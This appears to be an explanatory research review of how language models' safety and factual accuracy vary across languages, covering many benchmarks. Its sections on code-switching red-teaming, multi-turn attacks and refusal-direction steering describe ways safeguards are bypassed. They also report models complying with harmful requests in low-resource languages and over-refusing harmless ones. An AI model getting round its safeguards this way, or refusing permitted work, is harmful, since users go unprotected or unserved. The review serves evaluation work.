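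*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tests more recent models, with 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had the maximum safety score of 1.00, in English and overall. At two decimal places, though, one unsafe answer in a thousand and four in a thousand both give a score of 1.00, so the rate of unsafe answers could still differ fourfold between languages.

Other commercial models scored further below the ceiling, so their scores could vary more between languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. Since the overall score includes English, its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49. DeepSeek R1 scored lower in English (0.45) than overall (0.48). On average, the 12 models below the ceiling scored only 0.03 lower overall than in English.

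### Open models

Atil and colleagues found far larger gaps between languages in open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 6% of the HarmBench requests in English and 54% in Bengali. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was not reliably safer. It gave harmful answers more often than the 8B model in English and about as often in Telugu. It also gave them three times as often in English as in Spanish.

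In Swahili, Qwen2.5-7B appears much safer than a larger Qwen2.5 model, with an unsafe-answer rate of 17.0% compared with 39.5%. This may be because the smaller model writes worse Swahili, but Atil and colleagues did not report how many of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, September 2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B on 75 HarmBench requests, in English and in machine translations into five other languages. A small guard model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, labelled the answers. Anyone could repeat the test on a laptop in about two hours.

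| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% |

Together, the five other languages had 35 unsafe answers in 375, which Gaikwad found to be significantly different from English (p = 0.0013). That test treats the 375 answers as independent, even though they respond to the same 75 requests. A paired test avoids this problem by comparing the answers to each request in English and in the other language. It gives p-values of about 0.008 for Bengali and Swahili, 0.016 for Hindi and Yoruba, and 0.06 for Tagalog. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although no Yoruba speaker, for example, checked the Yoruba labels.

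Fifty of Gaikwad's requests came from the same standard part of HarmBench that Atil and colleagues used. On these, Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe-output rate was 4% in Swahili and 8% in Bengali, whereas Atil and colleagues reported 45% and 54%. Chance can't account for a gap this large, even with only 50 requests. Gaikwad's judge, Llama-Guard, may have missed many harmful answers, or Atil and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o, may have flagged many harmless ones. The translations may also have differed. Both studies found that the model was less safe in these languages than in English, but neither gives a rate that an analyst could rely on.

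Refusals are easier to recognise than harm. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) measured how often four open models refused 100 harmful requests in English and Somali:

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% |

Llama refused every request in English but answered 93% of the requests in Somali. Some of the Somali answers may have been incoherent or off the point, so the share that was harmful may be lower than 93%.

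Even open models are not always less safe in languages other than English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested several on translated requests. Olmo's unsafe-output rate on HarmBench rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation, and two Apertus models also became less safe in nearly every language. Gemma became less safe on only one of the two test sets, and the Llama model was most vulnerable in English.

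A similar split between open and commercial models appears when people speak to a model instead of typing. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight speech systems in five languages and found unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Open models accounted for most of this gap. Voxtral's rate reached 28% in Spanish and French, 15 percentage points above its English rate, although both are high-resource languages. Every commercial system had an overall rate of 3.1% or less. GPT-realtime2 was the safest, but 9.9% of its responses were safe only because it had misunderstood the request.

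### The same prompt in twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested whether a model treats the same prompt the same way in different languages. The researchers wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models produced 60,000 answers, and GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to a given prompt received the same label in every language only 12.8% of the time.

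One different label is enough to break agreement across all 12 languages, so full agreement can be rare even when most of the labels match. If each language independently had an 84% chance of getting the model's usual label for a prompt, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12).

The labels can also disagree when both answers are safe. If a model declines to discuss a caste stereotype in Hindi but explains in Odia why it is wrong, the two answers get different labels. The judge's instructions also allowed an appropriate refusal to be labeled either "safe" or "refusal", so two equivalent refusals could count as a disagreement. The 12.8% figure is evidence of inconsistency, but it doesn't measure how often changing the language turns a safe answer into a harmful one.

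The share of unsafe answers varied enormously between models:

| Model | Unsafe | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6% | 27.1% |
| Llama 4 | 5.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.7% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 49.5% | 16.0% |

These percentages are shares of all answers, and a quarter of the prompts were harmless questions, so they aren't unsafe-output rates in the usual sense. The judge also had instructions to label factually incorrect answers as unsafe, so some of Qwen's 49.5% may be ordinary mistakes, such as naming the wrong city as the capital of Kerala.

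The judge, GPT-4o, also missed some harms. In a sample of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 33 unsafe ones that it had labelled safe, and 15 harmless ones that it had labelled unsafe. If the sample is typical, the overall share of unsafe answers was somewhat higher than the reported 18.7%.

None of the 60,000 answers was to an English prompt, so they can't show how these languages compare with English. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), a smaller test of three models, included English. The models gave harmful answers to an average of 4.7% of harmful prompts in English, while one of them did so for more than 45% in Gujarati and Kannada. Hindi and Marathi had low rates of harmful answers and high refusal rates, so a test in Hindi alone would have missed the high rates in Gujarati and Kannada.

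### Refusing harmless requests

A model can be both too permissive and too restrictive in the same language. In IndicSafe, Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the harmless questions in Punjabi and 30.4% in Bengali, yet 45.5% of its answers overall were unsafe. Qwen1.5-7B refused 33.6% of the harmless questions in Hindi, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu. These are the worst cases, and Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini refused far fewer.

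Models can become less safe in a language without refusing more harmless requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately in 23 languages. Models refused harmful prompts less often in lower-resource languages but continued to answer harmless ones. Such a model works normally for users with harmless questions, so user complaints would not reveal the safety problem.

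*TukaBench* (2026) tested models on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, in English and several African languages. Models often refused close to half of them. The clearest difference between languages was that answers were off-target or incoherent more often in the African languages.

On ordinary questions, newer commercial models rarely refuse in any language. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages, with about 400 questions per language. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu (eight refusals), 1.5% in Swahili (six) and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused about two of the 3,600 questions across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

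### Loaded questions in Persian

An answer that goes along with a prejudice in the question can be unsafe even if it contains no dangerous instructions. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how chatbots handle such questions in English and Persian. ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) covered GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. ADL asked each model eight questions about the war and antisemitism, ten times in each language.

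ADL concluded that all four models identified and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English. When a question described American behaviour towards Iran as "Jewlike", Gemini's English answers called the word antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly discussed national interests and strategy. When asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok firmly rejected the idea in English, but some of its Persian answers said only that he was not one in the strictest sense.

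The Persian answers were also less informative. Several described the war as a possible future event. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links to sources, while its Persian answers contained none. A difference in web searching could explain both problems, and a similar difference may have contributed to the poor Spanish answers about voting in the ISD's election study.

ADL gives no failure rates, so the size of the gap is unknown. Its researchers read the answers for recurring themes, starting from GPT-4.1 summaries. They read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker reviewed only 20. The number of answers is also unclear, because ADL reports 800, but four models answering eight questions ten times in two languages would give 640.

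Some of these results are also open to interpretation. The Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common insult, and ADL acknowledges that it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. A Persian speaker might find it odd for a chatbot to explain that a familiar insult is insulting. But this doesn't excuse the Persian answers that treated an ongoing war as hypothetical, or explain Grok's hedging about the puppet claim.

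### How large is the gap now, and which way does it go?

For plain requests to the safest commercial models, the gap in unsafe-answer rates between English and a widely spoken language is probably no more than a few percentage points. For small open models, the gap can range from under ten points to nearly fifty in languages such as Bengali and Swahili, depending on the model and on whose labels one trusts. The disagreement over Llama-3.1-8B shows how much the labels may matter. For this reason, people checked the judge's labels in a ten-language test by government institutes, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

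English is usually the safest language, but in a study of 61 model configurations, 22 were least safe in English. A model's safety in English is therefore weak evidence of its safety in another language, such as Swahili, and a model that is unsafe in English is not necessarily worse in Swahili. The combined rates that developers publish for many languages don't show how safe a model is in each one, because an average can hide a high rate of unsafe answers in a single language.

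The gap also depends on the type of harm and the form of the request. In the five languages other than English that Gaikwad tested, 4% of standalone requests and 19% of requests with a supporting passage got unsafe answers. In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT was unusually unsafe in Bengali on questions about weapons and in Thai on questions about drugs. Atil and colleagues found that newer models usually resisted requests for harassment but were weaker on cybercrime and misinformation, so a test made up mostly of harassment requests would be a poor guide to the safety of a coding assistant in Thai.

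The results above are for single, plain requests. Marx and Dunaiski also tested longer conversations that spread a harmful aim over several messages. The models gave harmful answers in 53 to 84% of these conversations in English and 42 to 71% in Kiswahili.

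## What happens when a prompt mixes languages or is written locally instead of translated?

Models answer questions less accurately when an English prompt contains foreign words, but often more accurately when a prompt in another language contains English words. Mixing languages raised unsafe-output rates in tests from 2024, but those tests simulated attempts to get around safeguards, not ordinary bilingual use. Locally written prompts can expose harms that translated ones miss, but this depends on what makes them local. For example, swapping American names for Korean ones made models safer.

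### What clean translations leave out

A customer in Delhi might type "Mera refund kab aayega? Order cancel ho gaya tha" (When will my refund come? The order was cancelled). A translated benchmark would more likely contain formal Hindi in Devanagari script, with a Hindi word for "refund".

Speakers of Indian languages often use Latin letters when they mix in English, mainly because they are easier to type. Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers usually keep their own script. Hinglish, the mix of Hindi and English, has no standard spelling, so "nahi", "nahin" and "nhi" can all mean "no". *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) lists inconsistent spelling and the shortage of mixed text for training as persistent difficulties.

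Most mixed-language tests use text written by a language model, which is probably tidier than what people type. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a set of instructions that mix English with four Indian languages in Latin letters, may contain too little spelling by ear and too little mixing within words, such as "filmein", the English "film" with a Hindi plural ending.

### Which language supplies the grammar?

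Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, tested eight open models on multiple-choice questions about reading comprehension, general knowledge and logical inference. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns in English questions with Arabic, Chinese, French or German ones, and then did the reverse, putting English nouns into questions in the other four languages. Random guessing would get 25 to 33% right, depending on the task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for English and Arabic:

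| Model | Arabic only | Arabic with English nouns | English with Arabic nouns | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 48% | 47% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 44% | 48% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 52% | 52% | 61% |
| Allam-7B | 51% | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 66% | 66% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 66% | 65% | 69% |

Every mixed score is worse than the English score and better than the Arabic one. For an Arabic speaker who would otherwise write only in Arabic, adding English words is therefore more likely to help than to hurt.

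Mixing languages can itself slightly lower accuracy, even in languages that a model already handles well. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of questions correctly in German and in French, and 69% in English. It scored 66% on English questions with German nouns and 65% on those with French nouns, below its score in either language alone. On German and French questions with English nouns, it stayed at 68%.

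Warning the model that a question mixes languages doesn't reliably help. On English questions with Chinese nouns, the warning raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 65% to 72% but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 67% to 50%.

Questions that models must answer in their own words test for hallucination more directly than multiple-choice questions do. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 difficult factual questions of this kind. GPT-5.2 had rewritten each question as a mix of English and one of 12 other languages. The researchers scored the models by F1, which here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so a lower score can mean more false answers or more unanswered questions.

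GPT-4.1's score fell from 40.1 in English to 36.8 on the mixed questions, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 28.3 to 22.2. The average relative drop was about 11%. Winata and colleagues didn't test the other languages on their own, so we can't tell whether mixing caused the drop. Scores might have been even lower on questions written entirely in Hindi or Bengali.

Changing which language supplied the grammar made little difference on average. The mean F1 was 14.9 with English grammar and 14.4 with non-English grammar, though Llama-3.3-70B did better with non-English grammar. But native speakers rated the questions with English grammar as less natural, at 3.0 out of 5 compared with 3.9 for the others. In French the ratings were 1.1 and 3.2. A test built on English grammar may therefore be slightly too easy, and it uses sentences that few bilingual people would write.

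GPT-4.1 had its lowest score, 33.6, on questions mixed with Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra. Native speakers rated those questions at most 2.7 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable responses to garbled questions.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) measured hallucination directly and tested Hindi on its own as well as Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. When asked about the same facts, three models hallucinated substantially more in both Hindi and Hinglish than in English. The increase in plain Hindi means that mixing languages can't be the whole explanation.

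Singh also trained simple classifiers to recognise hallucinated answers from a model's internal activity. Classifiers trained on English or Hindi worked on Hinglish, with scores of 0.88 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those trained on Hindi worked more reliably on Hinglish than those trained on English. However, the Hinglish was synthetic, so hallucinations might be harder to detect in real messages.

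### Local languages in Latin letters

Winata and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu mixtures both in their native scripts and in Latin letters. They found no overall advantage for either, but some models were much more sensitive than others. The table gives the F1 score in native script, then in Latin letters:

| Model | Bengali | Hindi | Marathi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
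| GPT-4.1 | 35.3 → 35.7 | 37.4 → 37.4 | 35.7 → 35.1 | 36.0 → 36.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.6 → 19.3 | 23.4 → 21.6 | 23.1 → 18.4 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.7 → 11.8 | 17.8 → 14.6 | 19.2 → 11.7 | 13.9 → 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.4 → 9.7 | 8.3 → 8.1 | 7.3 → 8.7 | 6.9 → 7.7 |

The change of script hardly affected GPT-4.1, but it lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by a third in Bengali and by more than that in Marathi. Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with Latin letters in three of the four languages. An average over models would not show these differences, so a developer with Indian users needs to test the model it deploys in both scripts.

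### Everyday mixing and deliberate evasion

People who write to friends in Hinglish will probably write to a chatbot in Hinglish too. But someone who mixes languages to get past a safeguard can try again after each refusal and use whichever mixture works. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in 20 attempts is 46%.

An analyst needs to estimate harmful answers separately for people who mix languages every day and people who do it to evade safeguards. For everyday mixing, the analyst can multiply the number of harmful requests in ordinary mixed messages by the unsafe-output rate for such messages. For deliberate evasion, the analyst also needs to know how many people try it and how persistently. Applying a rate from an evasion test to all Hinglish traffic would greatly exaggerate the number of harmful answers.

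The best-known rates come from evasion tests of models that are now obsolete. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, used the 315 requests in MultiJail and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Unsafe-output rates were:

| Model | English | Korean | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 19.4% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4% | 16.6% | 29.5% |
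| Llama-3-8B | 16.3% | 22.5% | 33.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.1% | 27.4% | 43.2% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 20.5% | 30.2% | 46.7% |

In all six models, the rate for mixed-language prompts was nearly double the English rate or higher. The differences between columns are more reliable than the rates themselves, because Deng and colleagues found a rate of only 1.0% for GPT-4 on the same English requests. Claude 3 Sonnet was safer on mixed prompts than in Korean. Yoo and colleagues suspect that its developer, Anthropic, trained it on the English requests used to build MultiJail, many of which Anthropic had published.

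The mixed prompts contained nearly eight languages each on average, unlike ordinary writing. In a separate test of GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, mixtures of only two languages also drew more harmful answers than single-language prompts, though fewer than mixtures of many languages. Yoo and colleagues infer that bilingual people could easily get harmful answers by writing as they normally do. But the requests themselves were harmful, so the finding applies only to bilingual people who ask for something harmful.

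Another study, cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that mixing languages in a prompt bypassed GPT-3.5's safeguards in 67% of cases and GPT-4's in 40%. Both models are long out of date.

Newer work on mixed language has mostly measured other outcomes, such as stereotyping. *Safety Alignment Illusion* found that open models showed less stereotyping in Hinglish than in single languages, and suggests that they were trained on too little Hinglish to learn the associations. If so, they appear fairer because they understand Hinglish poorly.

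Participants in *Going PLACES* (2026) wrote mixed-language prompts for image generators. For 2.13% of the prompts, a guard model passed the original as safe but flagged the version with the foreign words translated into English. None of these studies reports an unsafe-output rate for ordinary two-language messages to a current commercial chatbot.

### Do local references make a model less safe?

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, wrote harmful requests in up to four versions to separate the effect of language from that of local references. The versions were in English or Korean and used American or Korean institutions and places. The requests concerned weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information. The researchers tested 14 models and scored the harmful content of each answer from 0 to 100, weighted by severity.

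On requests designed to get around safeguards, switching from English to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and switching to Korean references lowered it by about 4 more. The researchers had expected local references to make the models less safe.

They then tested short, plain versions of the same requests. The models answered 9.6% of these overall, and the average difference between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 percentage points. That average concealed large differences between models:

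| Models | Share of plain requests answered, Korean compared with English |
|---|---|
| Five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.5 points lower |
| Five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 | 6.0 points higher |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korean) | 15.0 points lower |
| Kanana 2 (Korean) | 7.1 points lower |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open (Korean) | about the same |

Lee and colleagues had refined the evasive prompts against American models, mostly in English, and translating them into Korean may have made them less effective. This would explain why the open models seemed safer in Korean on the evasive prompts but not on the plain ones. Translated evasive prompts can therefore make a model look safer than it would be against someone who writes such prompts directly in Korean.

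Models scored lower in Korean, and some also refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English.

### Harms that translation misses

Lee and colleagues mention two other Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, in which culturally adapted prompts drew more harmful answers than generic or translated ones. The results may disagree partly because the benchmarks use different meanings of "local." Replacing an American military base with a Korean one keeps the same harmful aim, and the model may know less about the Korean base. KSAFE-MM included new requests about sensitive episodes in Korean history and society, which may have no American equivalent. It also used images, which may have contributed to the difference.

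The clearest example of a purely local harm comes from Nigeria. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, said that toxic local products were safe for people. A benchmark translated from English would be unlikely to include questions about products that English speakers have never heard of.

Some test developers deliberately remove local material. Wang and colleagues built XSafety from a mostly Chinese benchmark and cut sentences tied to Chinese culture before translating the rest. This made the languages easier to compare but excluded many of the harms most specific to Chinese users.

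Newer benchmarks are built around local conditions. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 subcategories of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws. *BabelSafe* (2026) draws its rules from 17 regional regulatory sources and treats French in France and French in Canada separately.

Models may also produce more toxic output when a prompt is written locally rather than translated. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that found this difference between naturally written and translated text.

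### LinguaSafe and the Albanian set

LinguaSafe's 45,000 entries in 12 languages include texts translated from English, texts adapted to local customs, and texts collected from forums and social media in each language. In a sample of 500 adapted prompts, human reviewers still found errors in 12% of the Bengali ones after revision.

Ning and colleagues tested nine models, all since superseded. They combined the unsafe-output rate with the results of a test in which the model had to pick out the unsafe prompts from a list. Lower scores are safer:

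| Model | English | Czech | Hungarian | Thai | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 14.5 | 28.3 | 5.9 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 16.2 | 30.5 | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.6 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 29.9 | 26.7 | 20.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7 | 36.6 | 34.3 | 38.7 | 47.0 |

Ning and colleagues conclude from LinguaSafe that most models did much better in English, but English was the safest of the 12 languages for only four of the nine models. Claude's excellent result in Thai came with a high over-refusal rate. LinguaSafe contains both native and translated prompts but doesn't report separate scores for them, so it can't show whether native prompts drew more harmful answers.

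*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. The prompts cover 11 categories, such as self-harm, radicalisation and dangerous health advice, and average fewer than about nine words, like real messages to a chatbot. The paper reports no model results, so it provides a way to measure the unsafe-output rate in Albanian but doesn't give the rate. The set also has no category of harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal.

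Prompts written by a native speaker may still not resemble everyday language. The Albanian prompts are in the standard written language and don't systematically cover slang or the two main dialects, Gheg and Tosk. Zaghouani and colleagues warn that the set may therefore underestimate the risk.

### Comparing prompts that are not parallel

As with the Wikipedia questions in Sindhi and Hebrew, a higher unsafe-output rate may only mean that one language got harder prompts. Comparing several models can partly test this explanation. In LinguaSafe, GPT-4o and Claude scored about twice as badly in Hungarian as in English, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly better in Hungarian. If harder prompts were the only cause, all four models should have done worse in Hungarian. We still can't tell from this comparison how much of GPT-4o's gap is due to the language.

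Translating the local prompts into English would show more directly whether their content or their language accounts for the difference in harmful answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 12% of local Albanian prompts and 4% of a standard English set. If the rate for the Albanian prompts stays at about 12% after translation into English, their content explains the gap, but if it falls to 4%, the language does. Zaghouani and colleagues supply English translations with their prompts, but Google Translate produced them and nobody systematically corrected them, so they would need checking first.

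Local prompts can also be parallel across languages within a region. For example, the South Asian prompts of Pattnayak and Chowdhuri allow a fair comparison of Hindi with Tamil. Aya Red-teaming, another multilingual set, labels each harmful prompt "global" or "local", so an analyst could compare languages on the global prompts and report the local ones separately for each language.

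## Why do the rates differ between languages?

Models make more factual errors in some languages partly because they trained on less text in those languages, and partly because they often can't recall in one language what they learned in another. The main known cause of unsafe answers is that developers do most safety training in English, so a harmful request in Hausa or Yoruba may not trigger the refusal that its English version would. Nobody has a tested explanation for why a sizeable minority of models are instead least safe in English.

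### Facts that stay in one language

A model that has read little Hindi could still answer well in Hindi if it could draw on what it had read in English. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested how often models manage this. They looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They wrote 384 questions from these articles and translated each into the other 11 languages, with people checking the results. The models had to answer from memory.

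The overall score is the share of all cases in which a model answered correctly both in the article's language and in the language of the prompt. The transfer score is the same share calculated only over questions the model got right in the article's language.

| Model | Overall score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
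| Gemma-2-9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.8% | 23.5% |

Dividing the first score by the second gives the share of facts that a model gave correctly in the original language, which was 64% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Out of every 100 cases, Gemini failed to give the fact in the original language in 36, gave it in the original language but not in the language of the prompt in 22, and gave it in both in 42. The scores appear to count the original language as one of the 12, and any fact given correctly in that language automatically counts as transferred to it. Without the original language, Gemini's transfer score would be about 62%.

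The test, run on models from 2024 and early 2025, also shows where the failure occurs. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62% to 70%. Adding the article's title raised it to 76%, and supplying the text in the original language raised it to 96%. With that text, Gemini could almost always interpret the question and write the answer, so the main obstacle was retrieving the fact from memory.

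Models transferred facts more easily between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred all the German facts it had learned into Indonesian, but only 23.5% of the Portuguese ones into Japanese. Larger models weren't necessarily better at transferring facts. In Qwen2.5, the transfer score levelled off at around 14 billion parameters, while the overall score kept rising because the larger models had learned more facts.

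*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with much easier questions. The study tested 14 models in 13 languages on which country a city, artist or festival belonged to. Llama-3-70B got 2.4% of the questions wrong when the language matched the country, such as Arabic for Saudi Arabia, and 9.9% wrong otherwise. For Llama-3-8B, the error rates were 4.6% and 25.8%. Some of this difference may come from guessing, since a model that guesses "Saudi Arabia" when asked in Arabic will often be right about Saudi facts.

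The matching effect may help explain why ul Islam and colleagues found no link between a language's resources and its hallucination rate. They took each language's questions from its own Wikipedia, so most of the facts the models needed had probably appeared in their training data in the same language.

More English training text about a fact can help a model recall it in another language, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers trained an English model further on Persian text and altered the data to block routes to the answer other than transfer from English, such as shallow cues. They found that strong coverage of a fact in the English data was necessary for it to transfer to Persian, but not sufficient.

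Some apparent errors are correct answers in the wrong language. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a model that often gave the right answer in English when asked in another language that uses the Latin alphabet. Whether such an answer counts as a factual error depends on the grading rules.

### How to separate missing knowledge from failed recall

An analyst can put the same question to a model in the original language and in English, then sort the results into four groups:

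| | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in the original language** | The model can recall the fact in both | The model recalls it only in the original language, or the translation is faulty |
| **Wrong in the original language** | The model recalls it only in English, or understands the original language poorly | The model probably doesn't know the fact |

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) used more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school exams, professional tests and licensing exams. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English.

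Guessing complicates the method. With four options, a model that guessed independently each time would be right in both languages 6% of the time, in exactly one 38%, and in neither 56%, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence of whether a model knows a fact. Romanou and colleagues counted a fact as missing only if a group of 23 models did no better than chance in either language. Of the questions about particular regions, 13.6% met this test. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of missing facts.

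A model that answers a question correctly only in English may know the fact but understand the original language poorly. To check this, the researchers used questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as those in mathematics and physics. Suppose that switching from English to Hausa makes a model lose 20% of its correct answers on regional questions and 17% on physics questions. Only the difference of 3 percentage points suggests a particular problem with recalling regional facts. In the actual results, this difference was at most 5.8 points, although the loss on regional questions ranged from 9.3% to 57.5%. Most of the answers that were correct only in English therefore probably reflect general difficulty with the other language.

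The strongest models did better in the original language than in English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions with the same answer everywhere ("general") and on facts found mainly in local-language sources ("local"):

| Model | General, original | General, English | Local, original | Local, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
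| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1% | 69.7% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.5% | 53.8% | 29.5% | 35.4% |

Flawed translations may explain part of the strong models' advantage outside English. People didn't check all the translations, and Gemini scored almost 6 points lower in English even on general questions, where local knowledge can't help. But the difference was about twice as large on local questions, so the language in which a model learned a fact probably matters too.

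Translating users' questions into English before passing them to a model could therefore make the answers worse. On these local questions, translation would lower Gemini's exam score by about 12 percentage points and raise Llama-3.1-8B's by about 6, though exam scores are not hallucination rates.

Products that search the web depend less on recall, but the language of the question can still affect which source they follow. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language, covering facts too recent for the models to have learned. When only the article in the other language contained the answer, the five commercial models found it about equally often whichever language the question was in. The three small open models found it 12 to 18 percentage points less often when the question was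 in English. When the articles contradicted each other, models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. Two users asking in different languages could get different dates for the same event, and at least one date would be wrong.

### Does a refusal learned in English work elsewhere?

As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers that determine what it writes next. Researchers calculate a "refusal direction" by averaging these numbers over many harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. In English, the further a prompt moves the numbers in this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse.

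*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this direction also controls refusals in 13 other languages. Strengthening the signal along the English direction in Gemma-2-9B reduced the share of harmful requests the model complied with to 0% in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions computed from German or Thai prompts had similar effects, so the languages appear to share much of the refusal mechanism.

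Even so, the models were far from equally safe in every language. Before any changes, they complied with these shares of 572 translated harmful requests:

| Model | English | German | Arabic | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |

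The classifier checked whether the model complied or refused, so some of the Yoruba answers may have been too garbled to cause harm. In Gaikwad's much smaller test, the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 9.3% of requests in Yoruba. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain the pattern, since all three models did worse in Japanese than in Arabic, even though Arabic has much less text online.

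Wang and colleagues suggest that models distinguish harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. The German results fit this idea: on their measure of separation, Llama scored 0.22 in German and 0.50 in English. But poor separation can't be the whole explanation, because Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, even though it was far less safe in Yoruba.

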